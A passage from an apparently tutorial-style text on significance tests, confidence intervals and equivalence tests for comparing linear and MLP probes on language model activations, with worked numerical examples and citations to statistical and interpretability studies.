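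The null hypothesis is that a difference of any given size is as likely to be positive as negative. For accuracy, this means that the probes are equally accurate. For cross-entropy, it is a stronger claim than equal average loss. For example, an MLP could be slightly better than the linear probe on most examples and confidently wrong on a few, so that the average losses are equal but the differences are asymmetric. With a small test set, the test's false positive rate could then differ from 5%.

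AUROC has no separate value for each example, so the researcher has to swap the two probes' outputs on randomly chosen examples and recompute both AUROCs. The outputs must first be on a common scale, since one probe's scores may run from −3 to 3 and the other's from −40 to 40. The researcher can do this by replacing each score with its rank among that probe's 1,000 scores.

### DeLong's test for AUROC

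A faster method for AUROC comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It requires no resampling, because AUROC is an average over pairs and its variance has a formula. With *m* true and *n* false statements, the calculation amounts to the following:

1. For each true statement, find the share of false statements that the probe scores below it. The average of these shares is the AUROC.
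2. For each false statement, find the share of true statements that the probe scores above it. Their average is the AUROC too.
3. Do this for both probes, and subtract the linear probe's share from the MLP's for every statement.
4. Let *s₁²* be the variance of these differences among the true statements and *s₀²* among the false ones. Then

*z = (difference in AUROC)/√(s₁²/m + s₀²/n)*.

Suppose the 1,000 examples are 500 true and 500 false statements, and the AUROCs are 0.930 for the linear probe and 0.941 for the MLP. If the differences in step 3 have standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.12, the standard error is 0.0073, so *z* is about 1.5 and the p-value is about 0.13. The subtraction in step 3 makes the test paired, so a statement that both probes rank badly contributes little to the variance.

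DeLong's test applies to two fixed models and a test set that was not used to train either one. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, checked the test under these conditions by simulating 20,000 test sets for each of several settings. When the two models were equally good, it rejected the null hypothesis close to 5% of the time, with as few as 50 examples in each class. Two earlier papers had reported that it almost never rejects, but those results came from applying it to the models' training data.

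The R package pROC runs both DeLong's test and a bootstrap test. According to R Documentation's *roc.test*, the package returns an interval for the difference only with the paired DeLong test, so anyone using the bootstrap test has to compute the interval separately.

### Choosing between the tests

| Test | Suitable scores | Main assumption besides independent examples | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
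| McNemar | Accuracy | Enough disagreements for the chi-squared approximation; none for the exact version | Default p-value for accuracy |
| Sign-flip permutation | Accuracy, cross-entropy; AUROC with ranks | The probes' outputs are interchangeable if the null hypothesis is true | A p-value for cross-entropy, or for a small test set |
| Paired bootstrap | Almost any | The test set resembles the population | An interval, or a score with no formula |
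| DeLong | AUROC | Enough examples of both classes for the normal approximation | Default for AUROC |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror et al., 2018) gives a decision tree for choosing a test. It recommends a parametric test, such as the paired t-test, if the distribution of the test statistic is known. Otherwise it recommends the bootstrap or a permutation test, or a simpler test such as McNemar's if the dataset is too large for resampling. It ranks the simpler tests last because they ignore the size of each difference and so have less statistical power.

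This ranking is less relevant to probes. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so McNemar's test discards no information about the size of differences when it compares accuracy, and its exact version is a permutation test. Computing time rarely matters, because the probes don't have to be retrained and resampling 1,000 saved outputs usually takes seconds. Dror and colleagues also consider it a mistake to use a t-test on classification outcomes. But with 1,000 examples, a paired t-test on the differences of +1, 0 and −1 gives the same p-value as McNemar's test, 0.15, so a paper that used the t-test is unlikely to have reached a wrong conclusion because of it.

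A more common problem is leaving the test out. Dror and colleagues examined 180 experimental papers from a major 2017 conference on language processing. Of these, 63 reported a significance test, and 21 of those 63 didn't name the test.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

An approximate method can give 95% intervals that contain the true value less than 95% of the time. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) measured this shortfall in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They fitted a smooth distribution to each set of outputs from 19 models on each of 12 medical image classification tasks, then drew thousands of artificial test sets from it. They knew the true score in each case, so they could count how often an interval contained it.

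With ten test cases, the percentile bootstrap interval (step 5 above) contained the true accuracy about 91% of the time, while the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions, came close to 95%. By about 50 cases, the percentile bootstrap had reached 94%. Intervals for balanced accuracy needed about three times as many cases. Intervals for accuracy did badly at 50 cases only when the test set had unequal classes.

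André and colleagues found the percentile method the most robust overall. The "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the percentiles around the observed score, was usually the worst. Even a reliable interval can be too wide to be useful. For AUROC, the typical interval was wider than 0.05 even with 1,000 cases, which is larger than most gaps researchers have found between linear and MLP probes.

These results are for the score of one model. Testing the difference between two probes is harder in one respect, because the number of examples that only one probe gets right matters more than the size of the test set. Suppose that, out of 1,000 examples, there are four that only the MLP gets right and none that only the linear probe gets right. No bootstrap sample can then favour the linear probe, and fewer than 2% of samples contain none of the four. The percentile interval is therefore about 0.1 to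 0.8 points, which excludes zero. But the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.125, the probability that four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. With so few disagreements, the exact test is more reliable than the bootstrap interval.

### When the examples are not independent

All these tests assume that the examples are independent. Suppose the 1,000 examples are 250 statements, each in four paraphrases. If the MLP beats the linear probe on one paraphrase of a statement, it will probably do so on the others too, so four paraphrases provide less evidence than four separate statements.

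The variance of the average difference grows by a factor of about 1 + 3*r*, where *r* is the correlation between paraphrases of the same statement in the MLP's advantage over the linear probe. If *r* is 0.5, the factor is 2.5, and the 1,000 examples give the same precision as 400 independent ones. The interval of −0.5 to 3.3 points then widens to −1.6 to 4.4, and the p-value for the split of 60 to 34 rises from 0.007 to about 0.09.

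Preventing this error starts with the division into training and test data. All four paraphrases of a statement must go on the same side, as Mishra and colleagues arranged for the two versions of each medical question. Otherwise an MLP that memorises better will seem to have found more in the network. The analysis then has to use the statement as its unit:

- For the bootstrap, draw 250 statements with replacement and take all four paraphrases of each.
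- For the sign-flip test, toss one coin for each statement and reverse all four differences together.
- For a standard error, average the four differences for each statement, and divide the standard deviation of the 250 averages by √250.

McNemar's test does not account for correlation between paraphrases of the same statement, so a researcher using it has to keep only one paraphrase of each. DeLong's test has extensions that do. *Nonparametric ROC Summary Statistics for Correlated Diagnostic Marker Data* (2012) estimates differences in AUROC when each patient contributes several measurements, and reports good confidence interval coverage in simulations with 50 or 200 patients in each group.

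*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses both grouping and pairing, though not on probes. It compares how far the first step of training on insecure code would push a language model towards harmful answers with the effect of the same code presented as teaching material. Nadaf used the prompt as the unit of analysis because several answers to one prompt are correlated. The insecure version had the larger effect in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, and the sign-flip p-value was the smallest possible with 10,000 permutations.

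That result depended on pairing. The two conditions' values correlated at 0.99 across groups and overlapped almost completely. Cliff's delta, the chance that a random value from the first condition exceeds one from the second minus the chance of the reverse, was only 0.075. With 75 values on each side, an unpaired rank test on such a small difference would give a p-value of about 0.4. Nadaf calls the effect consistent rather than large, which fairly describes what a paired test can detect.

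It isn't always clear how to group the examples. The city statements in Marks and Tegmark's data come with and without "not", and many name the same country. Dror and colleagues list dependence between examples as an open problem in language research. Sentences in a test set often share an article or an author, and nobody knows how strongly this correlates the errors. A cautious choice is to group by the broadest feature that the probes might respond to, such as the country. This works only if there are enough groups, since a bootstrap over eight countries would be very unreliable.

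### Variation that comes from training the probes

Every test so far treats the two trained probes as fixed. Dietterich lists four sources of chance in a comparison: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the learning algorithm, and wrong labels. McNemar's test accounts only for the choice of test data and the labelling errors within it. If it rejects the null hypothesis, the researcher can conclude that this linear probe and this MLP differ in accuracy. Another training set, or another random start for the MLP, might reverse which probe is more accurate.

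This omission can make the interval much too narrow. Suppose the MLP's accuracy varies across random starts with a standard deviation of 1 point. Including this variation raises the standard error of the difference from 0.97 to about 1.4 points, and the interval from −0.5 to 3.3 becomes −1.3 to 4.1. Accounting for variation in the training data, which affects both probes, would widen it further.

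In Dietterich's experiments, McNemar's test never rejected a true null hypothesis more than 5% of the time, although he counted training variation as part of the null hypothesis. His datasets were small, so chance in the test data probably outweighed other sources of variation. But with a larger test set of 100,000 examples and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error from the test data falls to about 0.1 points, so two MLPs that differ only in their random initialization could easily be "significantly" different.

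Cross-validation alone doesn't solve this, because its training sets overlap. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran DeLong's test on predictions from 10-fold cross-validation and found false positives 21% of the time.

Whether the omission matters depends on the claim. A test that treats two trained probes as fixed is appropriate for choosing which one to use as a detector, because those exact probes will be deployed. But the claim that an MLP can decode more than a linear probe from these activations is about two training methods, so testing it requires training each type of probe more than once.

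## Testing across folds, layers, models and datasets

Training each kind of probe several times gives several differences in accuracy. What a researcher can conclude from them depends on what changed between runs. The researcher may want to make a claim about two trained probes, two ways of training them, or datasets and models in general. Dietterich considers the last kind of question perhaps the hardest in machine learning.

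Each kind of claim needs its own kind of repetition.

| Claim | What has to vary | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| This MLP is more accurate than this linear probe | Test examples | McNemar, sign-flip |
| Training an MLP on these activations gives a more accurate probe than training a linear one | Training data and random starts as well | Corrected t-test, 5×2 cross-validation |
| MLPs generally do better than linear probes | Datasets and models | Wilcoxon, Friedman |

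Ten thousand test statements are a large sample for the first claim, but only a single observation for the third if they all come from one dataset and one model.

### Folds and random starts

Suppose a researcher runs 10-fold cross-validation on 1,000 statements, so that both probes train ten times on 900 statements and are tested on the other 100. The MLP leads by 2.5 percentage points on average, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 3.04. An ordinary paired t-test gives

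*t = 2.5/(3.04 × √(1/10)) ≈ 2.6*.

With ten differences the 5% threshold is 2.26, so the result looks significant (p ≈ 0.03).

The t-test assumes that the ten differences are independent, but any two of the training sets share 800 of their 900 statements. If those statements happen to suit the MLP, its lead grows in most folds at once. This shared effect does not increase the spread between folds, so the test underestimates the uncertainty. In Dietterich's experiments, the 10-fold t-test gave somewhat too many false positives.

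Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction. Suppose *J* differences each have variance *σ²*, and any two have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average then has variance *σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)*, while the variance that a researcher calculates from the *J* differences is *σ²(1 − ρ)* on average. Dividing one by the other shows that the calculated variance needs to be multiplied by

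*1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)*,

not by 1/*J*. Nobody knows *ρ*, so Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the share of the data in the test set. Here that is 0.1, and 0.1/0.9 is 1/9. The corrected statistic is

*t = 2.5/(3.04 × √(1/10 + 1/9)) ≈ 1.79*,

which is below 2.26 (p ≈ 0.11). The 95% interval for the MLP's lead widens from 0.3–4.7 points to between −0.7 and 5.7.

Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for random splits, in which the researcher draws a new test set each time. They assumed that it makes no difference which statements a probe trains on, so the results from two splits are correlated only because their test sets overlap by chance. In 10-fold cross-validation, the test sets never overlap and the correlation comes from the training sets, which the derivation ignores, so the correction is only a rule of thumb. Researchers can stay closer to the derivation by using random splits. Nadeau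 and Bengio found little gain in power beyond 15 splits, and *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) suggests about 25.

Leaving out the correction is a serious error with random splits. If the MLP led by only 0.5 points on average over 200 splits, with the same standard deviation, the uncorrected *t* would be 2.3, and running more splits would push it higher. The corrected *t* would be 0.48, and no number of splits could raise it above 0.5. In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, which used samples of 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset, the uncorrected test rejected true null hypotheses far more often than the intended 10%. The corrected test's rejection rate was close to 10% or slightly below it.

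Later studies disagree about how well such methods work. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) found that uncorrected intervals from repeated splits contained the true error too rarely in every case, while all the other methods it tested came close to 95%. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that, over 1,833 datasets, ordinary 95% intervals from cross-validation contained the true value only about 55% of the time. Nadeau and Bengio's correction raised this to only about 76%, so a corrected p-value just below 0.05 is still weak evidence. The results may differ partly because the 2020 paper estimated the average error of the classifiers it had actually trained, which is easier than estimating the average over all possible training sets.

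Dietterich's own solution is the 5×2 cross-validation test. The researcher splits the data into two random halves, trains both probes on each half, tests them on the other, and repeats this with four more random splits. Each split gives two differences in accuracy, and *sᵢ²* is the sum of their squared deviations from their average. The statistic is

*t = d₁/√((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5)*,

where *d₁* is the first difference from the first split, and the 5% threshold is 2.57. Dietterich put a single difference in the numerator because he found that the average over folds was occasionally far from the truth. He recommends the test for algorithms that are cheap enough to run ten times.

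However, the choice of which difference goes first is arbitrary and could change the result. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that such factors could affect the outcome and proposed a version that combines several of these statistics. It had fewer false positives and more power. Another problem for probes is that each one trains on only 500 of the 1,000 statements, so an MLP may not show an advantage it would have with 900.

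Repeating the training with new random starts covers even less. Penalised logistic regression gives the same probe every time, so 20 starts on one training set measure only the variation due to the MLP's initial weights. It is better to average over the starts within each split and enter one difference per split into the test. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) uses a similar rule, with each random seed contributing one observation to a test. One of its comparisons instead pools the raw counts from all seeds, which treats events within the same run as independent.

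### Several datasets

For a claim about datasets in general, the sample size is the number of datasets. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two algorithms. Here are invented accuracies, in percent, for three probes on eight datasets:

| Dataset | Linear | Forest | MLP | MLP minus linear | Rank of difference |
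|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.2 | 78.5 | 93.3 | +3.1 | 8 |
| B | 88.4 | 80.1 | 88.0 | −0.4 | 2 |
| C | 84.0 | 79.2 | 85.2 | +1.2 | 5 |
| D | 91.5 | 88.7 | 92.1 | +0.6 | 3 |
| E | 76.3 | 77.0 | 78.3 | +2.0 | 7 |
| F | 95.1 | 90.4 | 94.2 | −0.9 | 4 |
| G | 81.7 | 70.9 | 83.3 | +1.6 | 6 |
| H | 87.9 | 82.6 | 88.2 | +0.3 | 1 |

The last column ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The ranks add up to 2 + 4 = 6 for the two datasets on which the linear probe won, and to 30 for the six on which the MLP won. If neither probe were better, each rank would be equally likely to count towards either sum. With eight datasets, the smaller sum has to be 3 or less for significance at the 5% level, so the MLP's advantage is not significant (p ≈ 0.11).

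Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon test to a paired t-test because a point of accuracy may not mean the same thing on two datasets, and because there are usually too few datasets to check whether the differences are normally distributed. The Wilcoxon test is also less sensitive to outliers. A gap like the −0.35 in Lugoloobi and colleagues' results, probably a failure of training, would dominate an average over eight datasets, but in the Wilcoxon test it counts only as the largest rank.

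The test cannot give a significant result with five datasets or fewer. Even if the MLP won on all five, the two-sided p-value would be 2/32, or 0.0625. Adding more cross-validation folds does not help, because eight datasets with ten folds each are still eight observations. Demšar advises averaging the folds within each dataset. The averages need no correction for overlapping training sets, since the test estimates variation from the differences between datasets.

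Demšar also objects to counting only the datasets on which a difference is significant. Suppose one algorithm beat another on all 1,000 datasets tested, but never by a significant margin. The count of significant wins would be zero, even though such a consistent result would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

To compare linear, forest and MLP probes together, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the probes within each dataset. In the table, the average ranks are 1.25 for the MLP, 1.875 for the linear probe and 2.875 for the forest. With *N* datasets, *k* probes and average ranks *Rⱼ*, the statistic is

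*χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]*,

which comes to 10.75 here. Demšar recommends converting it to a less conservative statistic,

*F = (N − 1)χ²/(N(k − 1) − χ²)*,

which is 14.3, well above the 5% threshold of 3.74. (Both thresholds are approximate for so few probes and datasets, but exact tables lead to the same conclusion.)

This shows that the three probes are not all equally good, but not which of them differ. For that, the Nemenyi test requires two average ranks to be at least

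*q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))*

apart, where *q* is 2.343 for three probes. That makes 1.17. The MLP and the forest are 1.625 apart, so the MLP is significantly better than the forest. The linear probe is within 1.17 of both. Demšar warns against describing such a probe as belonging to both groups, because all the researcher can say is that the data do not settle where it belongs. García and Herrera (2008) describe more powerful procedures for comparing every pair.

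The Wilcoxon test is more direct if the question is only whether the MLP beats the linear probe, because the forest's scores can affect the Nemenyi test's comparison of the two. On dataset E, for example, the forest scored between the MLP and the linear probe, so their ranks differed by two instead of one.

### Models from the same family

All these tests require the datasets and the models to be independent. Lee and colleagues' nine combinations came from three models and three datasets, so a test that treated them as nine independent observations would overstate the significance of its results. If an MLP beats a linear probe on one dataset because of how the false answers are written, it will probably do so for all three models.

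Models from one family usually share much of their architecture and training data. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests three interventions on six models, using components that it links to both sycophancy and lying. Of the 18 results, 14 are significant after correction for multiple tests. However, the six models come from three families, since three are sizes of Gemma-2 and two are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Nine of the 14 significant results come from Gemma-2, and the correction doesn't account for the similarity of models within a family. Results from three sizes of one model do show that an effect holds across sizes, but they are little evidence that it would hold for a model that another company trained on other data.

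A researcher can average the results within each family and treat each family as one observation. With three families, the Wilcoxon test cannot give a significant result and a t-test would use only three differences, so it is better to report each family's results separately and restrict the claim to the models tested.

### Correcting for 96 comparisons

Comparing a linear probe with three alternatives (say a random forest and two sizes of MLP) at every layer of a 32-layer language model requires 96 tests. If there were no real differences, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce 4.8 significant results on average. Finding five layers at which some alternative "significantly" beats the linear probe is therefore about what we would expect by chance.

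The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/96 ≈ 0.00052. This keeps the probability of any false positives at 5% or less. Holm's method gives the same protection and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/96, the next with 0.05/95, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls something weaker, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/96, and rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose these are the seven smallest of the 96 p-values, and the rest are above 0.05:

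| *i* | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00010 | 0.000521 | 0.00052 |
| 2 | 0.00040 | 0.000526 | 0.00104 |
| 3 | 0.00053 | 0.000532 | 0.00156 |
| 4 | 0.00120 | 0.000538 | 0.00208 |
| 5 | 0.00280 | 0.000543 | 0.00260 |
| 6 | 0.00300 | 0.000549 | 0.00313 |
| 7 | 0.01500 | 0.000556 | 0.00365 |

Bonferroni rejects the first two hypotheses, Holm the first three, and Benjamini–Hochberg the first six. The fifth p-value is above its own threshold, but the method rejects it anyway because the sixth is below. Papers often report this as an adjusted p-value. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives the formula

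*q₍ᵢ₎ = min over j ≥ i of (p₍ⱼ₎ × M/j)*,

where *M* is the number of tests. For the fifth result this is 0.0030 × 96/6 = 0.048.

Demšar considers the false discovery rate less suitable for comparing algorithms, because the researcher has to decide what rate is acceptable. It is still common in work on activations and suits a search for layers to study further. If the claim is that an MLP beats a linear probe at one particular layer, Holm's method is the better choice, because a single false positive would make the claim wrong. Benjamini–Hochberg also requires the tests to be independent or positively related, which is plausible for neighbouring layers. Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the tests are related.

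Permutation tests need many permutations to reach these thresholds. With 1,000 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.0010, so neither Bonferroni nor Holm could reject any hypothesis, however large the difference. Reaching 0.05/96 takes at least 1,919 permutations, and with exactly that many, none can give a difference as large as the observed one. Benjamini–Hochberg could reject hypotheses with 1,000 permutations, for example if two of the 96 tests had the smallest possible p-value, but it could never reject only one.

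Another solution is to run fewer tests. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* divides each model's layers into five depth bins for one of its analyses. Doing the same here would leave 15 comparisons and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, which 1,000 permutations are enough to reach.

### Choosing the best layer

Many papers report only the layer where a probe did best. Suppose the linear probe and the MLP are equally accurate at all 32 layers, and the difference at each layer has a standard error of 0.97 points, as in the earlier example with 1,000 test statements. If the layers' errors were independent, the MLP's largest lead would average about 2 points. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so this average would actually be lower, but still above zero.

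The simplest remedy is to choose the layer in advance. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) takes its main layers from earlier work on the same model. It chooses the penalty and the number of components by cross-validation on the training and validation questions only, keeping all texts about the same question in one fold.

If there is no earlier work to go by, nested cross-validation keeps the choice away from the test data:

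1. Divide the data into ten outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run a second cross-validation within the other nine, and choose the layer and penalty that score best there.
3. Train the probe with those settings on all nine folds, and score it once on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer fold, and do the same for the other kinds of probe.

With 32 layers, five penalties and five inner folds, this takes 8,010 fits for each kind of probe. The resulting score measures the whole procedure of choosing a layer and then probing it. It may not describe any single layer, because the chosen layer can differ between outer folds.

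A permutation test can also account for the search across layers by repeating that search in each permutation. To test the MLP's largest lead across 32 layers, the researcher tosses one coin for each test statement and, if it lands heads, reverses the sign of that statement's difference between the two probes at every layer. The researcher then averages the differences at each layer and records the largest lead. Repeating this procedure 1,000 times gives 1,000 maxima, which are compared with the observed largest lead to get the p-value. Using the same coin at every layer preserves the similarity between layers, so the correction is no stricter than necessary. The test also produces only one p-value, so 1,000 permutations are enough.

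Testing whether a probe beats chance at its best layer requires shuffling the labels many times and retraining the probe at every layer after each shuffle. This is fast for ridge regression because its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) measured 2.4 seconds for 2,000 permutations with this shortcut and estimated 1.9 hours for refitting the probe each time. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, MLPs or random forests.

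### When correcting for the search is not enough

Braun's aim is to detect contamination, meaning that a language model saw benchmark questions during training. His ridge probe tries to tell the suspect questions from reference questions that the model has probably not seen. The two sets may also differ as text, so he trains a "nuisance" classifier on features such as character sequences, length and averaged token embeddings. The obvious statistic is

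*T = max over layers of (probe accuracy − nuisance accuracy)*,

recomputed in full for every shuffle of the labels. This corrects properly for the search over layers.

In simulations without any contamination, however, the false positive rate of this statistic rose with the number of features in the nuisance classifier, from 3% with 96 features to 53% with 400 and 98.8% with 1,200. The text differed between the simulated sets, and with limited data, classifiers with more features were worse at detecting this difference. Their accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, so the probe appeared to detect something beyond the difference in text. Shuffling the labels does not expose this error, because it also removes the difference in text.

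Braun therefore tests how accuracy changes with depth. He weights the layers' accuracies with weights that sum to zero, so nuisance accuracy that is the same in every layer cancels out. Differences in text can also become easier or harder to decode in deeper layers, so he measures this trend by running the probe on two halves of the reference set, then subtracts it. In a simulation where the decodability of the text grew by half with depth, the subtraction reduced the false positive rate from 72% to 5%.

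He applied this test to a model whose developers had deliberately put benchmark questions in its training data. One of four tests was significant (p = 0.0075), and it would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests (corrected p = 0.03). But that result came from questions repeated seven times. The same questions repeated 50 times gave no significant result, although more repetition should have made the effect stronger.

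This happened because the subtracted pattern depends on how the researcher splits the reference set, and the permutations had all used the same split. When Braun tried eight splits, the pattern varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution. Including that variation raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

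## Showing that two probes do not differ: equivalence tests and Bayesian analysis

Braun's corrected p-value of 0.0745 was not significant, so his test missed real contamination. A test can miss a difference between two probes in the same way, so finding that the MLP was not significantly better than the linear probe does not show that the property is linearly encoded.

This mistake is common in other fields too. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them drew that conclusion from a non-significant result.

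Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, found that such data rarely supported equality. They compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, and 341 of the 540 comparisons showed no significant difference. A Bayesian analysis gave a probability above 95% that the two classifiers were within one percentage point of each other in only 74 of those 341 comparisons, and left the other 267 undecided. Of the 74, 40 came from a single pair, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of the same tree.

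### Power

In the running comparison, the MLP led the linear probe by 1.4 points on 1,000 test examples (87.4% against 86.0%), with a standard error of 0.97 points and a p-value of 0.15. If the MLP's true lead were 2 points and the probes still disagreed on 9.4% of examples, McNemar's test on a test set this size would give a significant result only about 54% of the time (the test's power). A researcher who treated every non-significant result as proof of equality would therefore miss a 2-point lead nearly half the time.

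*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimates power by simulation. The researcher assumes how often two models will disagree and how the disagreements will split, draws thousands of artificial test sets, runs the planned test on each, and counts how many results are significant. In the paper's example, where a new model is 2 points better than an old one and the two agree on 90% of examples, the power is about 0.25 with 500 test examples and nearly 0.80 with 2,000. If the models agreed on 97.5% of examples, 500 would be enough for similar power, because there would be fewer disagreements that cancel out and only add noise.

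Low power also makes significant results overstate the difference between probes. With 500 examples, a true lead of 2 points reaches significance only when chance inflates the measured lead, so the significant leads in the simulation averaged about 4 points.

Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the observed difference, because the result only restates the p-value. Assuming that the true lead equals the observed 1.4 points gives a power of about 30% here, and so would the same calculation for any other comparison with a p-value of 0.15. The assumed difference should come from earlier work or from what the researcher considers important. The rate of disagreement can come from validation data, which a researcher who has tuned both probes already has.

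### Two one-sided tests

No test on a sample can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out. A researcher can, however, rule out differences large enough to matter. The first step is to declare an equivalence margin, here 2 points, before seeing the results. The null hypothesis is then that the probes differ by at least 2 points, and the researcher tries to reject it with two one-sided tests (often abbreviated TOST):

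- Against a lead of 2 points or more for the MLP: *z* = (1.4 − 2)/0.97 ≈ −0.62, so p ≈ 0.27.
- Against a lead of 2 points or more for the linear probe: *z* = (1.4 + 2)/0.97 ≈ 3.51, so p ≈ 0.0002.

Equivalence requires both p-values to be below 0.05, so the researcher reports the larger one, 0.27, which does not show equivalence. The researcher doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because both must be significant.

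The 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. Equivalence requires the whole interval to lie between −2 and 2 points, but this one runs from −0.2 to 3.0 (1.4 ± 1.645 × 0.97). The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error at its own end.

Lakens distinguishes four outcomes of testing for both a difference and equivalence. The first row below is the running example, and the others are invented.

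| Lead ± standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 ± 0.97 | −0.5 to 3.3 | −0.2 to 3.0 | Undecided |
| 0.3 ± 0.5 | −0.7 to 1.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | Equivalent |
| 2.5 ± 0.9 | 0.7 to 4.3 | 1.0 to 4.0 | Different, perhaps by enough to matter |
| 1.0 ± 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Different, but by less than the margin |

The claim that a linear probe is good enough depends only on the MLP's lead, so the first of the two tests is sufficient. An MLP that scores far below the linear probe would pass this test easily, but such a score usually means that the MLP was badly trained. Lakens makes the general point that careless work can produce equivalence, so a skeptic has more reason to doubt a finding of "no difference" than a finding of a difference.

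### How many examples equivalence takes

If the true lead is 1.4 points, the upper end of the interval has to come down from 3.0 to 2.0, which takes just over 7,000 examples. The lead would by then also be clearly significant, as in the last row of the table. But 7,000 examples are enough only if the observed lead is no larger than the true one, which happens about half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the number is roughly

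*n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × D/(m − d)²*,

where *D* is the share of examples on which the probes disagree, *m* the margin and *d* the true lead. With *D* = 0.094, *m* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.014, this is about 16,000. (If the true lead is zero, 1.28 replaces 0.84, because the interval can then miss the margin at either end.)

| True lead of the MLP | Examples for an 80% chance of a significant difference | Examples for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points |
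|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to detect | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 29,500 | 2,600 |
| 1.0 | 7,400 | 5,800 |
| 1.4 | 3,800 | 16,000 |
| 2.0 | 1,800 | Not possible |

If the probes are truly equal, halving the margin quadruples the number of examples needed. A 1-point margin would require about 8,000. At this rate of disagreement, a test with 1,000 examples could never show equivalence within 1 point, because its 90% interval extends 1.6 points to either side of the estimate.

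### Choosing the margin

Researchers have to set the margin before seeing the results, because someone who had already seen the interval of −0.2 to 3.0 could choose a margin of 3.1 and claim equivalence. For the same reason, Lakens wants the margin stated in the abstract of any paper that claims equivalence.

The best equivalence margins are based on how large a difference matters in practice. In studies of back pain, patients start to report feeling "slightly better" when their rating falls by about 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, so a smaller difference between treatments is arguably unimportant. If someone will use a probe as a detector, a 2-point drop in accuracy means 20 more errors per 1,000 statements, and the user can judge whether that is acceptable.

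A margin is harder to choose for claims about encoding, because no theory predicts how far an MLP should outperform a linear probe if the encoding is partly nonlinear. One guide is how much the score changes between reasonable ways of fitting a linear probe. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on instruction-tuned models, changing the penalty moved the linear probe's mean AUROC by 0.022, so a much smaller MLP lead would be hard to attribute to nonlinearity. Benavoli and colleagues use a margin of 1 point of accuracy for classifiers in general, which they call reasonable but do not derive.

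The margin also has to be small enough that the equivalence test can fail. If the linear probe is right 98.5% of the time, no MLP can lead by more than 1.5 points, so a 2-point margin guarantees the desired conclusion. Defining the margin as a share of the linear probe's errors may work better. If the linear probe's accuracy is 86.0%, a 2-point lead would remove one in seven of its errors.

When there is no other basis for choosing the margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the study has adequate power to reject. With 1,000 examples, this would be about 2.8 points. This approach makes the study's resource limits explicit, but it gives smaller studies wider margins. As Lakens acknowledges, the test result doesn't show that a difference inside the margin is unimportant to everyone.

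### When more test examples don't help

A claim about training methods also needs enough training runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the variance from the test examples from the variance from the random training seed. The first shrinks as the test set grows, but only more runs can reduce the effect of the second.

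Knopov and Shvai were motivated by an earlier study in which Knopov compared two ways of training a type of image model. The mean AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not show equivalence (p = 0.33). The study had only two runs of each method, and Knopov and Shvai calculate that such a design had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs of each method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

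Probes take much less compute to train than image models, so this problem is easy to fix. If the MLP's accuracy again varies between random starts with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of a comparison based on a single start is at least 1 point, even with a million test statements. Averaging ten starts lowers that minimum to about 0.3 points.

### Bayesian analysis of the same data

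Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible difference between the probes is before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, from which the researcher can calculate the probability that the difference lies in any given range.

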